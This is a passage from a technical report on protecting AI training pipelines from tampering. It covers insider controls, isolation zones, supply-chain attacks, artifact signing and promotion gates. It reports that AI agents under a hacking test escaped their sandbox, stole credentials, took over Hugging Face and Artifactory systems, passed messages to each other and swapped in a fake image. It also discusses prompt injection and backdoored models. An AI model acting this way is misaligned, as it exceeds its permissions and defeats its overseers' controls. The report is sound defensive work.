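RAND advises developers to start by reducing the number of people who can access the weights, setting up insider-threat programmes and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks. An insider-threat programme usually combines background checks, monitoring for unusual activity and a way for colleagues to raise concerns.

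The example developer could match these measures to what each person can change. The five collectors can write only to quarantine, so ordinary employment checks may be enough. The 12 curators propose changes that others review, and the developer might log their access to sensitive files. The four approvers and four administrators can do the most damage, so the developer should reserve the most intrusive measures for these eight people: fuller background checks, physical security keys and separate computers for sensitive work.

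RAND's levels concern theft more than tampering, and a control that works against one may do little against the other. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a limit on outgoing data can slow a thief considerably. It has no effect on someone who brings in a couple of megabytes of poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne say there is no equivalent framework for integrity. A developer that claims level 3 protection may therefore still allow one engineer to edit a dataset alone.

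### Keeping filters both secret and correct

Filter code needs to be kept secret as well as protected from unauthorized changes. Secrecy conflicts with review, which works better when more people can read the code. To limit what any one insider knows, Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work among teams, so that one handles spam, for example, and another looks for hidden messages.

In the example pipeline, the seven filtering engineers include two of the four approvers. If all seven and the other two approvers can read every filter, an attacker has a 4.4% chance per year of getting the complete set through one of their accounts. Dividing the five remaining engineers into two teams lowers that chance only to about 2.0%, because each approver can still read everything. The developer could also assign two approvers to each team, so that nobody can read every filter. The chance then falls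 to 0.05%, but neither team can update its filters when one of its approvers is away.

Banerjee and Aarne recognise that this separation makes engineers less productive and may produce worse filters. For example, the two teams might not notice that the spam filter removes formatting that the other filter needs to find hidden messages. The separation also concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system.

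Secrets about methods are also harder to contain than files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which applies the earlier scale to techniques and know-how, points out that people can share some of these in a brief conversation or learn them by looking at a screen. An attacker might not need the code if an internal service lets any employee test documents against the filters. The developer should limit how many documents each account can test, and log the tests.

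Developers who publish their filters give up this secrecy but gain outside reviewers. Graf and colleagues could measure how many planted comments survived Olmo 3's filters because the tools were public. Developers with public filters still need strict control over who can change the version that the pipeline runs.

### Executives who can override the rules

Senior managers can defeat the two-person rule by telling two approvers to sign. Banerjee and Aarne worry that executives might have a model trained to secretly serve their interests, especially if AI capabilities advance faster than the rules governing them. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as evidence of what can happen when company leaders face too little accountability.

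The approval system can at least deny executives special powers. In the example pipeline, the chief executive has no account that can write to the data, and an urgent change needs two approvals like any other. If an executive orders an urgent change, the system sends a record to a board committee or an outside auditor and keeps a copy that company staff can't delete. Approvers should be able to report improper orders to the committee, and managers should need the committee's consent to remove an approver.

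This makes abuse harder to hide, but an executive could still replace all four approvers over time or pay for a separate training run elsewhere. The records would help only if someone outside management read them and had the authority to intervene.

### AI agents that write code

AI systems now write much of the code that these rules govern. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic acknowledges on its Alignment Science Blog that, in the worst case, a model could deliberately insert bugs that undermine safety work and make the next generation of models less safe.

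An agent should have a separate account for each task, and its access should end when the task does. It can propose changes, but it should not be able to approve them, edit the tests used to check its work or change the approval system. Each proposal should name both the agent and the engineer who requested the work. That engineer counts as an author, so someone else should approve the change. Otherwise, one person could use an agent to make a change that nobody else has reviewed.

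A second AI system can review the proposal and point out problems, but its approval should not replace a person's. Two copies of the same model probably miss the same problems, and if the model has a backdoor, both copies have it. Models built by different companies would be more independent, though they may have been trained on some of the same web data.

Agents also give outsiders a new method of attack, indirect prompt injection, in which an agent uses its own permissions to carry out instructions hidden in a web page or a vendor's file. One remedy, based on Biba's low-water mark policy, is to lower an agent's access as soon as it reads untrusted material. An agent that had read a vendor's delivery could still summarise it, for example, but an agent that had not read it would have to write any change to the filter code.

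The volume of work may be the hardest problem. If agents increased the number of proposals from 20 to 100 a day, each of the four approvers would need 12.5 hours a day to review their share. Appointing 12 approvers would reduce this to about four hours each, but would raise the yearly chance that an attacker controls two of their accounts from 0.015% to 0.16%.

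## Isolating the machines that process data and train models

Access rules limit what each account may do, but an attacker can gain a program's access without stealing a password. If a data-processing program opens a hostile file that lets an attacker take control of it, the attacker can do whatever the program was allowed to do. Isolation limits the damage by restricting in advance what each machine can reach.

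### How a file can attack the program that reads it

Some files carry code by design. A file in Python's pickle format, long a common way to store model weights, can run code as soon as a program loads it, and some datasets come with a script that runs on the user's machine to read them. A developer can refuse such formats at intake. Other files contain no code but exploit a mistake in the parser, the part of a program that turns raw bytes into usable data. For example, a file might give its length as ten records but contain a thousand, and a parser that doesn't check the count would write the extra records over other parts of the program's memory.

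Configuration files can be dangerous too, because some programs treat parts of them as instructions. Rankiteo describes a 2026 flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models, that let a malicious model configuration file run code on the machine that loaded it. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw.

The example developer takes in 1,050 TB of data a year, or about 10.5 million files of 100 MB, and programs open most of them before any person does. Those programs belong in the least trusted zone. A zone is a group of machines with the same rules about what may enter and leave. Under Biba's low-water mark policy, a worker (a machine that processes data automatically) would drop to the lowest integrity level as soon as it read one of these incoming files, even if the developer owns the hardware and wrote all the code.

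### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets on its workers, for example to show visitors the first few rows. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in this processing and ran code on a worker. The intruder then took over the machine the worker was running on, collected credentials for cloud services and clusters, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

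Hugging Face published this account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. They had escaped from the test environment and gone looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI emphasised stolen credentials while Hugging Face emphasised a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later technical report largely reconciles the two accounts. The agents found users' credentials exposed on the internet, which gave them accounts that could upload data, and then used hostile datasets to attack the workers.

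The agents went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Several features of the system helped them:

- The workers held lasting secrets. One of the weaknesses exposed a worker's passwords and access tokens, according to Hugging Face's later timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes.
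- The clusters shared a tool for managing access. A credential for that tool let the agents list about 54 destinations.
- The private network trusted anyone with the right credentials. The agents used stolen ones to connect an outside machine, which got them past the network protections around the company's source code.
- The workers could reach Hugging Face's public site. The agents left commands in a public dataset, and their program on the workers checked it every five seconds. A rule that blocked every address except the company's own would not have stopped this.

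Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its software images and published packages were clean. It said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests. But OpenAI reports that the agents also altered a private code repository and proposed merging the change. The proposal was closed without being merged.

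The lack of tampering may owe more to the agents' goal than to Hugging Face's isolation of its systems. The agents were looking for answers and had no reason to poison anything. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who says the agent ran every destructive cloud command in simulation mode. Someone trying to plant a backdoor could have used the same access with less restraint.

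Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because staff struggled to tell real malware from test code that the agents had scattered around. Rebuilding is much easier when machines are designed to be disposable. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

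### Zones for the example pipeline

Rapid7, a security company, advises designing any system that automatically processes outside datasets with hostile input in mind. The example developer could do this with an intake zone, curated storage, a training zone, a release zone and a few machines that prepare software.

In the intake zone, the crawler and the upload service can reach the internet but can write only to quarantine. Separate workers open the files and convert them to plain text. Each worker has no internet access and gets one batch to read and temporary permission to write to one output folder. When the batch is finished, the system destroys the worker and starts the next one from a clean image. With batches of 10 GB, a year's intake needs 105,000 workers, or about 290 a day. If each takes 30 seconds to start, the restarts use only 875 machine-hours a year.

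Each batch should contain files from only one vendor, so that a hostile vendor can't alter another's data. Web pages are harder to separate this way, and an exploit in one page could take over a worker and rewrite every other page in the batch. The filters should therefore run later, on different workers that read only the converted text. If the same worker opened and filtered a file, an exploit in the file could take over the worker and make the file pass the filters.

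The transfer into curated storage is one-way. A program on the storage side collects the converted text, so the intake workers need no credentials for curated storage and can't read anything in it. The program accepts only plain text with a few fixed fields, and it rejects malformed records rather than repairing them, because repair would require a more complicated parser.

The training zone has no general internet access. Jobs there read an approved dataset and prebuilt software images, and write checkpoints and logs. Release machines have their own storage and administrators, so an intruder in a training job can't replace the weights that users receive.

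| Boundary | What crosses, and in which direction | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and intake | Pages, deliveries and feedback come in; the crawler's requests go out | The intake program hashes and records each file on arrival |
| Intake and curated storage | Converted text goes into storage; nothing comes back | The transfer program checks the format, and two approvers review each new dataset version |
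| Curated storage and training | One approved dataset version goes to training, read-only | The training job compares each shard with the approved root hash |
| Software preparation and training | Finished software images go to training | Two people approve the code, and the scheduler checks the image's hash |
| Training and staff | Logs and measurements come out | The log server limits their size and format |
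| Training and release | Candidate weights go to release | Evaluators test them, and release engineers compare their hash with the approved one |
| Release and public servers | Approved weights go out | The deployment service checks the hash again |

Wherever possible, the receiving zone should start the copy, as the transfer program does, so that the sending zone never holds a credential for the receiving zone.

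A model's commands can also be hostile input. During post-training and evaluation, a developer may let a model run commands, browse files and write programs. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing this kind of work. The example developer should treat machines that run a model's commands like intake workers. Each machine should receive the files for its task, return only the result, and then be destroyed. These machines should not share a network with the jobs that update the weights.

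### What each kind of separation survives

A zone's strength depends on how the developer separates it from the others. The usual options differ in which failures they survive.

| Separation | What it survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Containers, which share one operating-system kernel (its core) | A program that misbehaves within its normal permissions | A flaw in the shared kernel |
| Virtual machines, each with its own kernel | A flaw in the kernel of one virtual machine | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines, or in a service they can all reach |
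| Separate cloud accounts | A stolen administrator credential that works in only one account | A login system or administrator with power over both accounts |
| Physically separate networks | An attack that depends on a network connection, including one through the cloud provider | A harmful file that staff carry in, or an insider |

Incidents in OpenAI's own systems illustrate the first two rows. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to get out of a container and take control of the machine beneath it. Ten days earlier, other agents had taken control of the virtual machine around their test environment. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It instead reached the internet through Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied the test machines with software packages. Network controls can therefore still work after an attacker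 controls the machine, but a shared service can give the attacker a way around them.

Hugging Face's access tool caused similar damage at a higher level because it connected otherwise separate clusters. The example developer would have the same problem if it created four cloud accounts and let all four administrators manage every account. It could instead assign two administrators to intake and training and the other two to storage and release. An attacker who stole one administrator's credentials would then reach at most two of the four zones, though each pair would have trouble covering holidays.

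OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code. It also restricts network access around each sandbox and, independently, around the whole cluster. It is adding controls to stop compromised machines from changing their own network rules. During the 19 July attack, agents that controlled a cluster created public entry points that could have exposed some internal machines to internet traffic. Developers should manage a zone's network rules from outside the zone, so that an attacker who takes it over can't change them.

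Staff could carry the example corpus into a physically separate training network on five 24 TB disks, and would need to do so only once, before the pretraining run. Code fixes and new post-training data arrive much more often, and staff would have to inspect and carry in each update. A developer might therefore use physical separation only for the approved weights and separate cloud accounts elsewhere. Unlike trusted execution environments, none of these options protects a program from the operator of the machine it runs on.

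### Software packages as a way in

Training code depends on hundreds of third-party packages, which in turn depend on others. An installer usually downloads them from a public index such as PyPI, the main one for Python. A malicious package runs with the permissions of the job that loads it, so it can read credentials, alter data or change the training.

PyTorch had such a compromise in December 2022. Its nightly builds, experimental versions published daily, needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the standard installer gave priority to PyPI's copy. Anyone who used that installer to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious copy. Once a program loaded the package, it collected the computer's settings, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home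 folder and sent them out. Stable releases of PyTorch were unaffected.

The uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, but nobody had verified this, according to Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI*. PyTorch switched to a package with a new name and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

The malicious package sent its data inside DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses. Many networks forward these lookups even when they block other outgoing traffic, so the training zone should resolve only internal names.

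Three practices would have prevented the torchtriton substitution or limited its effects:

- An internal mirror is a server that holds copies of approved packages, and the developer's machines install only from it. It must reserve the names of private packages, or it could import the same confusion from PyPI.
- A pinned version specifies exactly which release to install. The developer should pin the package's hash as well, because an attacker can reuse a version number but not the hash.
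- A hermetic build assembles software from a declared list of files, with no network access. If a script tries to download something extra, the build fails.

The mirror can become a target itself, as Artifactory did. OpenAI had given many research machines the same Artifactory credential, and by May 2026 agents were using the server to leave each other messages. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the server offline, blocked the vulnerable paths and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. By 9 July, an agent had found another flaw and reached the internet. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that environment.

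Agents also tricked Artifactory into storing their own software image under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run the substitute. A machine that requested the trusted image by hash instead of by name would have rejected the substitute.

The example developer can reduce both risks by keeping the mirror out of the training zone. The machines that prepare software use the mirror to assemble a complete image. Training jobs receive only that image and its hash, so an intruder in a training job has no package server to attack.

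None of this helps if the approved package was already malicious. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CSA Post-Mortem Confirms 172-Package AI Supply Chain Campaign* describes two waves of attacks, known as Shai-Hulud/Megalodon, that compromised 172 AI-related packages and 5,561 code repositories, including the official toolkit of the French developer Mistral AI. The article attributes these figures to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The attack also produced valid signed records of how the software was built, so checking for them would not have been enough. These figures don't measure how many training systems installed the packages.

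The developer can set the mirror to accept new releases only after two weeks, in the hope that someone else discovers any malicious code first. This delay would have kept out the fake torchtriton package, which PyTorch discovered within five days. It would not stop an attack that goes unnoticed for more than two weeks.

### What isolation costs

Delaying package updates also delays security fixes. The kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July was recent but already public, and attackers have time to use such flaws if a machine always runs two weeks behind. The developer needs a faster process for urgent fixes, in which two people review the change and the new image goes to a few test machines first.

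Debugging takes longer because engineers can't install a diagnostic tool or open an outside website from a failing training machine. If each of the ten research engineers loses half an hour per working day, the team loses about 320 hours over the 90-day run. Better logs save some of that time, but every new type of log is another path out of the zone. When OpenAI tightened its controls after the intrusion, it acknowledged that this came "at the cost of research velocity".

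The zones also need extra copies of the data. A copy of the corpus for training adds about $2,100 a month to the storage bill and may take a few hours to transfer. This is a minor burden for a pretraining corpus that rarely changes, but copying is more irritating for post-training researchers, who may want to try several small datasets in an afternoon.

Exceptions to the isolation may do the most damage, because each one can look reasonable. For example, an engineer needs a package from the internet, a vendor's tool has to report its licence, or a failing job needs a temporary connection to an old storage server. If the developer grants one exception a week, the boundary has 52 openings after a year if none are removed, but only about two at any time if each expires after two weeks. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to create a gap, so reviewing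 each request separately isn't enough. The security team should also try every day to reach the internet from inside the training zone, both directly and through any service the zone can use, and treat success as an emergency.

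## Signing artifacts and checking them before each stage

Isolation restricts which machines can exchange files, but files must still move from intake to storage, then to training, then to release. The receiving machine needs evidence that the previous step produced exactly this file, using approved code and data. A pipeline can supply this evidence by signing a record of each step. A promotion gate then admits an artifact to the next stage only if the required records are present and valid.

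### The records for one dataset

Suppose a vendor delivers new fine-tuning examples to the example developer. A filtering job turns them into a dataset, and a training job fine-tunes the base model on that dataset. A conversion job then stores each parameter in one byte instead of two, which shrinks the weights from 140 GB to 70 GB. Evaluators test the converted model. The table shows the record from each step. Its hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

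| | Filtering | Training | Conversion | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input hashes | Delivery a41f | Dataset 7c02, base weights 19be | Weights e5d3 | Weights 8f60, test set d210 |
| Code version | 3b91 | 88a7 | 51ce | 0c4d |
| Environment | Software image 6f1a | Software image b3e8, GPU driver version | Software image 42d9 | Software image 97b5 |
| Settings | Quality threshold | Learning rate, passes over the data, random seed | One byte per parameter | Answers per question |
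| Output hash | Dataset 7c02 | Weights e5d3 | Weights 8f60 | Results f35c |
| Signer | Filtering service | Training scheduler | Conversion service | Evaluation service |

An investigator can trace the released weights, 8f60, back through e5d3 and 7c02 to the vendor's delivery. If a storage administrator edits the dataset after filtering, its hash changes to, say, 90d1. No filtering record lists 90d1 as an output, so the scheduler blocks training on it. Two approvers must still sign 7c02, because the filtering record shows how a program made the dataset, not whether anyone found it acceptable.

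The service that runs a step should write the record, since an engineer writing it by hand could leave out an input by mistake or on purpose. However, the service can list only the inputs it tracks, and a training script might download other text during the run. Cutting off the training zone's internet access therefore also makes its records more reliable.

### Linking the steps with in-toto

in-toto is an open framework for recording and checking the steps that produce a piece of software. Its basic record is a "statement", which contains the names and hashes of the files it describes and a "predicate" with details such as settings. As Gan and Ghodsi (2025) explain in *Sentry*, an envelope combines the statement with a signature, and an outer bundle adds the certificates or public key needed to check it.

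Matching hashes link one step's output to the next step's input. in-toto also lets the pipeline's owner write a policy that specifies who may perform each step and the order of the steps. Suppose an engineer trains on delivery a41f without filtering it first. Every signature would be valid and every hash would match, but the resulting weights would fail a policy that requires each training dataset to come from a filtering step.

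### What SLSA levels say about the build service

The records are only as trustworthy as the build service, the system that runs a step and writes its record. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a specification for grading build services. Its *Build* track has four levels, which the table applies to the filtering job.

| Level | Requirement | What it addresses | Filtering job |
|---|---|---|---|
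| 0 | None | Nothing | An engineer runs the filter on a laptop and keeps no record |
| 1 | A record of how the software was built | Mistakes and missing documentation | The engineer saves an unsigned record |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build | The filtering service signs the record automatically |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build | The job also can't reach the signing key or interfere with other jobs |

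At level 2, an intruder who takes over a training job might reach the signing key and forge a record. Level 3 guards against this by having the scheduler sign from outside the job. The intruder can still make the job write bad weights, and the scheduler will accurately record the hash of those weights. Showing that the job performed the claimed computation requires other methods.

The build levels provide little information about who wrote the code. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, which added a Source Track for threats that arise while people write, review and manage source code. This matters for filters because a hardened service will still run a filter that someone has weakened.

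*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) argues that SLSA and the signing system Sigstore largely overlook the history of the data and how a model changes over time. A developer can include dataset hashes in the records, as above, but a SLSA level alone doesn't show that the developer has included them.

### How Sigstore ties a signature to an identity

An ordinary signing key may last for years, and whoever steals it can sign until somebody notices. Sigstore uses a new key and a short-lived certificate for each signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a model:

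1. The training job gets a token from an identity provider, stating which person or automated job it represents.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The job signs the model.
4. An append-only log stores the signature and certificate, and returns a proof that the entry exists.

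A verifier can use the proof to check the signature after the certificate has expired. The company can also watch the log for signatures it didn't expect. The log doesn't stop a dishonest signer from signing two models and giving them to different users, although Google, which helped develop the model-signing tools, claims that it makes this impossible. The log would contain both signatures, but someone would have to check it to discover the deception.

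If the example developer doesn't want a public log to show when its training jobs finish, it can run a private copy of Sigstore, but it should then send the log's latest hash to an outside auditor, as with its dataset log. Whichever log it uses, it should keep each proof beside the artifact. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* warns that the operators will eventually shut down the public log started in 2025, after its successor is running.

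### The OpenSSF Model Signing specification

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, adapted these tools for models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of its software library on 4 April in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented the file format as a separate standard in June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

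The signing program hashes each file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It can also divide large files and hash the pieces. It lists the file paths and hashes in an in-toto statement, signs the statement, and stores the result in a separate file. Because one signature covers the whole list, the check fails if an attacker combines this year's weights with last year's configuration, which separate signatures for each file would not detect.

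The verifier checks the signature and the signer's identity, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. According to the documentation for Red Hat's *rh-model-signing*, a version of the library, users must configure this check themselves because it has no sensible defaults. With Sigstore, that includes specifying whose signature to expect. If a download script accepted any valid signature, an attacker could sign a malicious model under their own name and it would pass the check.

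The library ignores files related to Git, a version-control system, so a signature doesn't cover them. A developer should therefore copy only the files on the signed list into the next zone.

The specification allows a signed bundle to include datasets. Because the library treats a model as a folder of files, it can hash a folder of training data the same way. At an assumed 150 bytes per entry, a list of hashes for the example pipeline's 1,048,576 shards would take up about 157 MB. That is manageable, but a signed record containing only the Merkle root would be far smaller. The project still lacks a signature type designed for datasets, which project lead Mihai Maruseac described as future work in OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future*.

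He also said that version 2 would put many signed records in one file. Each file now holds one statement, so a model that goes through many steps could need dozens of files. One proposal puts each record on its own line, but an attacker could then delete a line unnoticed. A gate can guard against this by listing the records it requires. For example, if the gate requires a passing evaluation, an attacker would gain nothing by deleting a failed one.

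### Adoption by late 2026

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's podcast dates the practice to April, and Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* to July, perhaps because the dates refer to different milestones. NVIDIA signs with its own certificate, which its instructions tell users to download from the same service as the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace a model, its signature and the certificate together. Users who already have a trusted copy of the certificate should check against that copy.

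OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity. By July 2026, Maruseac said, Kaggle's software generated the signature at upload and Kaggle's servers verified it. This helps users tell whether a model came from Meta or an impostor. It can't reveal a change made between training and upload, because the signature covers whatever the uploader sends.

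The library is still fairly new. Version 1.1, from October 2025, added support for hardware security keys, and Maruseac said in July 2026 that version 1.2 would follow soon. The package listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels the software "Alpha", despite the announcement of a stable release. Red Hat's *Release Notes* describe support for signing and verifying models on its cluster software. DepScope, a site that rates software packages, lists about 1,600 weekly downloads of the library, which is weak evidence that few teams sign models routinely.

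Maruseac described automatic checks in training frameworks such as PyTorch as a possible future development, so most developers would have to add the checks themselves. Signing is further along for ordinary software, where PyPI has supported Sigstore records since November 2024. ONNX, a project for moving models between frameworks, publishes these records for its PyPI packages, so users can confirm that ONNX's own build service made and published a package. This check would expose a replacement uploaded from a stolen personal account.

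### Replacing the finished weights

An attacker with enough access can replace the finished model instead of tampering with the dataset. If an administrator overwrites the approved weights (hash 8f60) with backdoored weights (hash 2bb7) after evaluation, the deployment service finds no evaluation record for 2bb7 and blocks their release.

If the tampering happens before evaluation, the evaluators may test 2bb7, miss the backdoor and sign passing results. The gate must therefore also require a conversion record for 2bb7 and a training record for the weights that were converted, both of which are missing in this case.

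Evaluators should test the converted weights because those are the ones users receive, and conversion may change how a model behaves. Each server should check the hash again when it loads the model because an attacker could tamper with the file after deployment. At 1 GB per second, one core would need 70 seconds to hash a 70 GB file.

Restart copies need the same protection. Maruseac mentions cases in which interns altered a checkpoint and a colleague's job then resumed from the damaged weights. If the example developer saves a restart copy every 250 steps, as the Apertus team did, it makes one about every 33 minutes. A copy of a 70-billion-parameter model with its optimiser state might be 1 TB, which 64 cores could hash in about 16 seconds if storage can supply the data fast enough. The scheduler can sign that hash, and the job can check it before resuming.

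### A gate that can allow, quarantine or block

Developers also use third-party models and software, often with incomplete records. Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate that determines what happens to each artifact before training, fine-tuning or deployment. They divide the publisher's claims into training claims and release claims. Training claims identify the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run that produced the artifact. Release claims cover its identity, its file format, whether it contains code, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions it needs.

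The gate compares these claims with evidence, such as signatures, in-toto records and its own scans. It then allows the artifact, quarantines it for a person to examine, or blocks it, and records the reasons. Tan and colleagues don't assume that every artifact has trustworthy records, because many publishers don't sign anything.

They work through the case of a team that wants to fine-tune a third-party checkpoint from a public hub. In the example pipeline, a post-training researcher might request one whose weights are in the code-carrying pickle format. Suppose the gate finds the following:

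| Check | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Pickle | No trusted machine may load it |
| Signature | None | The publisher's identity is unconfirmed |
| Training records | None | The data and code are unknown |
| Scan without running the file | No known malicious code | Not enough to admit it, because scanners miss things |

The gate quarantines the checkpoint because there is no proof of an attack but too little evidence to admit the file. The researcher can see in the gate's record what is missing, along with a suggestion to ask the publisher for a signed copy in a permitted format. The developer could also load the file on a disposable machine with no access to anything valuable. If the file starts an unexpected program or tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks the file.

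Safetensors is a common safe format. A safetensors file contains a short description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, and has no place for a program. The developer could convert the quarantined weights to safetensors on the disposable machine. A training job could then load them without running the publisher's code, though the program that reads the file could still have flaws.

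Converting the checkpoint would not remove a backdoor, because a backdoor is stored in the values of the weights, and it would not show where the checkpoint came from. The example developer might therefore allow the converted checkpoint in isolated experiments but not release any model derived from it. The other files in the download also need checking, because the configuration-file flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library did not depend on the format of the weights.

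Tan and colleagues' paper proposes an evaluation but reports no results. They plan to test the gate on a substituted software package modelled on the PyTorch attack, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and checkpoints with backdoors. They would measure delays, exceptions, false alarms on harmless files, and the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A high share would not by itself show that the gate is useful, since a gate that quarantined everything unsigned would also score well. The false-alarm rate and the staff time needed to clear the quarantine will probably matter more to a developer.

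### Atlas and Sentry

Atlas and Sentry both produce evidence that a pipeline could check before each stage, but they produce it at different points. Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues, runs pipeline code in trusted execution environments and records each transformation of a dataset or model. Sentry hashes datasets and models on the graphics processor (GPU) that will use them, which catches changes made in storage or in transit.

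At each step, Atlas checks the records of the inputs, runs the code in the protected environment, and signs a new record with a key generated there. The new record includes the hashes of the input records, so altering an old record breaks the link between steps. A verifier first checks the signatures and file hashes, then the evidence about the machine, and finally the chain of earlier steps.

Atlas added less than 8% to training time in Spoczynski and colleagues' small preliminary tests, and reusing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. They acknowledge that support for attesting GPUs is incomplete. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in a large training run, so Atlas would have to attest them before its records could be used to verify most of the computation.

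Checking files on a CPU before they go to the GPU can be slow. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Some systems also copy files straight from storage to the GPU, which bypasses any check on the CPU. Sentry addresses both problems by hashing files on the GPU. It splits the work among thousands of threads, each hashing a small block, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.

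Sentry's fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. The highest figure is for SHA-3. For SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions to compute, the best result was about 52 times as fast. The CPU also hashed each model as one continuous stream, so splitting the work among its 64 cores would have narrowed the gap. Signing took another 9 milliseconds. Gan and Ghodsi tested nothing larger than GPT2-XL, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs.

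Training programs usually shuffle their data, which complicates checking a dataset as it arrives. Sentry hashes each example and adds the hashes so that the total is the same in any order. With small batches, the checks took 13% of data-processing time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset, compared with 41% and 76% on the CPU.

However, the total is complete only after the last example. If the example pipeline's pretraining run read its corpus once, Sentry could take up to 90 days of training to report an altered document. Checking each shard against the Merkle root as the job reads it would catch the change before the model trained on the altered document. Sentry's method is better suited to short fine-tuning runs, or to a first pass over the data before training begins.

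### Ways past the checks

Signatures, like hashes, don't reveal poison already in the vendor's delivery, so the gate should also require evidence about the content, such as a sample review and a limit on the vendor's share of the dataset. If the developer later discovers the poison, GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that organises such records into a searchable graph, could list every model whose history includes a41f.

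A thief who steals a signing identity can get new certificates from Sigstore until someone notices the theft. The example developer can detect this by comparing the log with the scheduler's list of jobs. A signature with no matching job should trigger an alarm. The gate could also wait a day after a model's log entry appears, to give the security team time to react before release. If the gate requires separate signatures from the training and evaluation services, a thief can't get a model through with only one stolen identity.

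An attacker who takes over the build service itself can do more damage, because they can run altered code and sign a false record. Google says its guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. The Shai-Hulud/Megalodon attack on software packages, which produced valid build records, shows that this assumption can fail. SLSA's level 3 and trusted execution environments make a takeover harder, but they depend on the software and hardware that must still be trusted.

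The developer can also repeat a step on machines with different administrators and compare the output hashes. This works for filters that always give the same output for the same input. If the developer repeats a random 10% of batches, it has an 88% chance of catching an attacker who altered 20 of them, but only a 10% chance if the attacker altered one. Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents could easily fit in one batch, so the developer should repeat all the filtering for the relatively small post-training sets. Sampling the pretraining corpus would mostly catch cruder attacks.

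This evidence is useless if nobody checks it. Carlini and colleagues found that most of the popular download scripts for web datasets ignored published hashes. The example scheduler can make the check unavoidable by withholding a job's credential for reading a dataset until the gate approves the dataset. The gate can verify Sigstore's records offline, so an outage of the public log need not stop work or give anyone an excuse to turn off the gate.

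An attacker may also replay an old model that has a known weakness, just as an administrator could restore an old dataset with its valid manifest. OpenSSF's signed list shows which files belong together but not whether a newer version exists. As with datasets, the deployment service should accept only the hash in the current release approval and keep a list of withdrawn versions. Developers sometimes have to restore an older model when a new one fails, so two people should be able to reapprove the older model's hash unless that version is on the withdrawn list.

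## Verifying the training run itself

Signed records identify a training job's inputs and outputs, but they don't show that the job computed those outputs from those inputs. If an intruder on a training machine adds 250 unapproved documents to the batches in memory, the dataset in storage still matches its root hash, and the scheduler still signs the hash of the resulting weights.

Comparing hashes can't expose tampering during the training run, because the weights change at every step and nobody knows the correct hash for step 400,000 until someone has computed all the steps before it. A developer can instead train on hardware that attests to the program it runs, repeat part of the run on other machines, or require a mathematical proof of the computation. The example developer would use these methods to check its own staff and any cloud company whose machines it rents. Customers or regulators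 could use the same evidence to check the developer.

### Attestation from the processor to the training job

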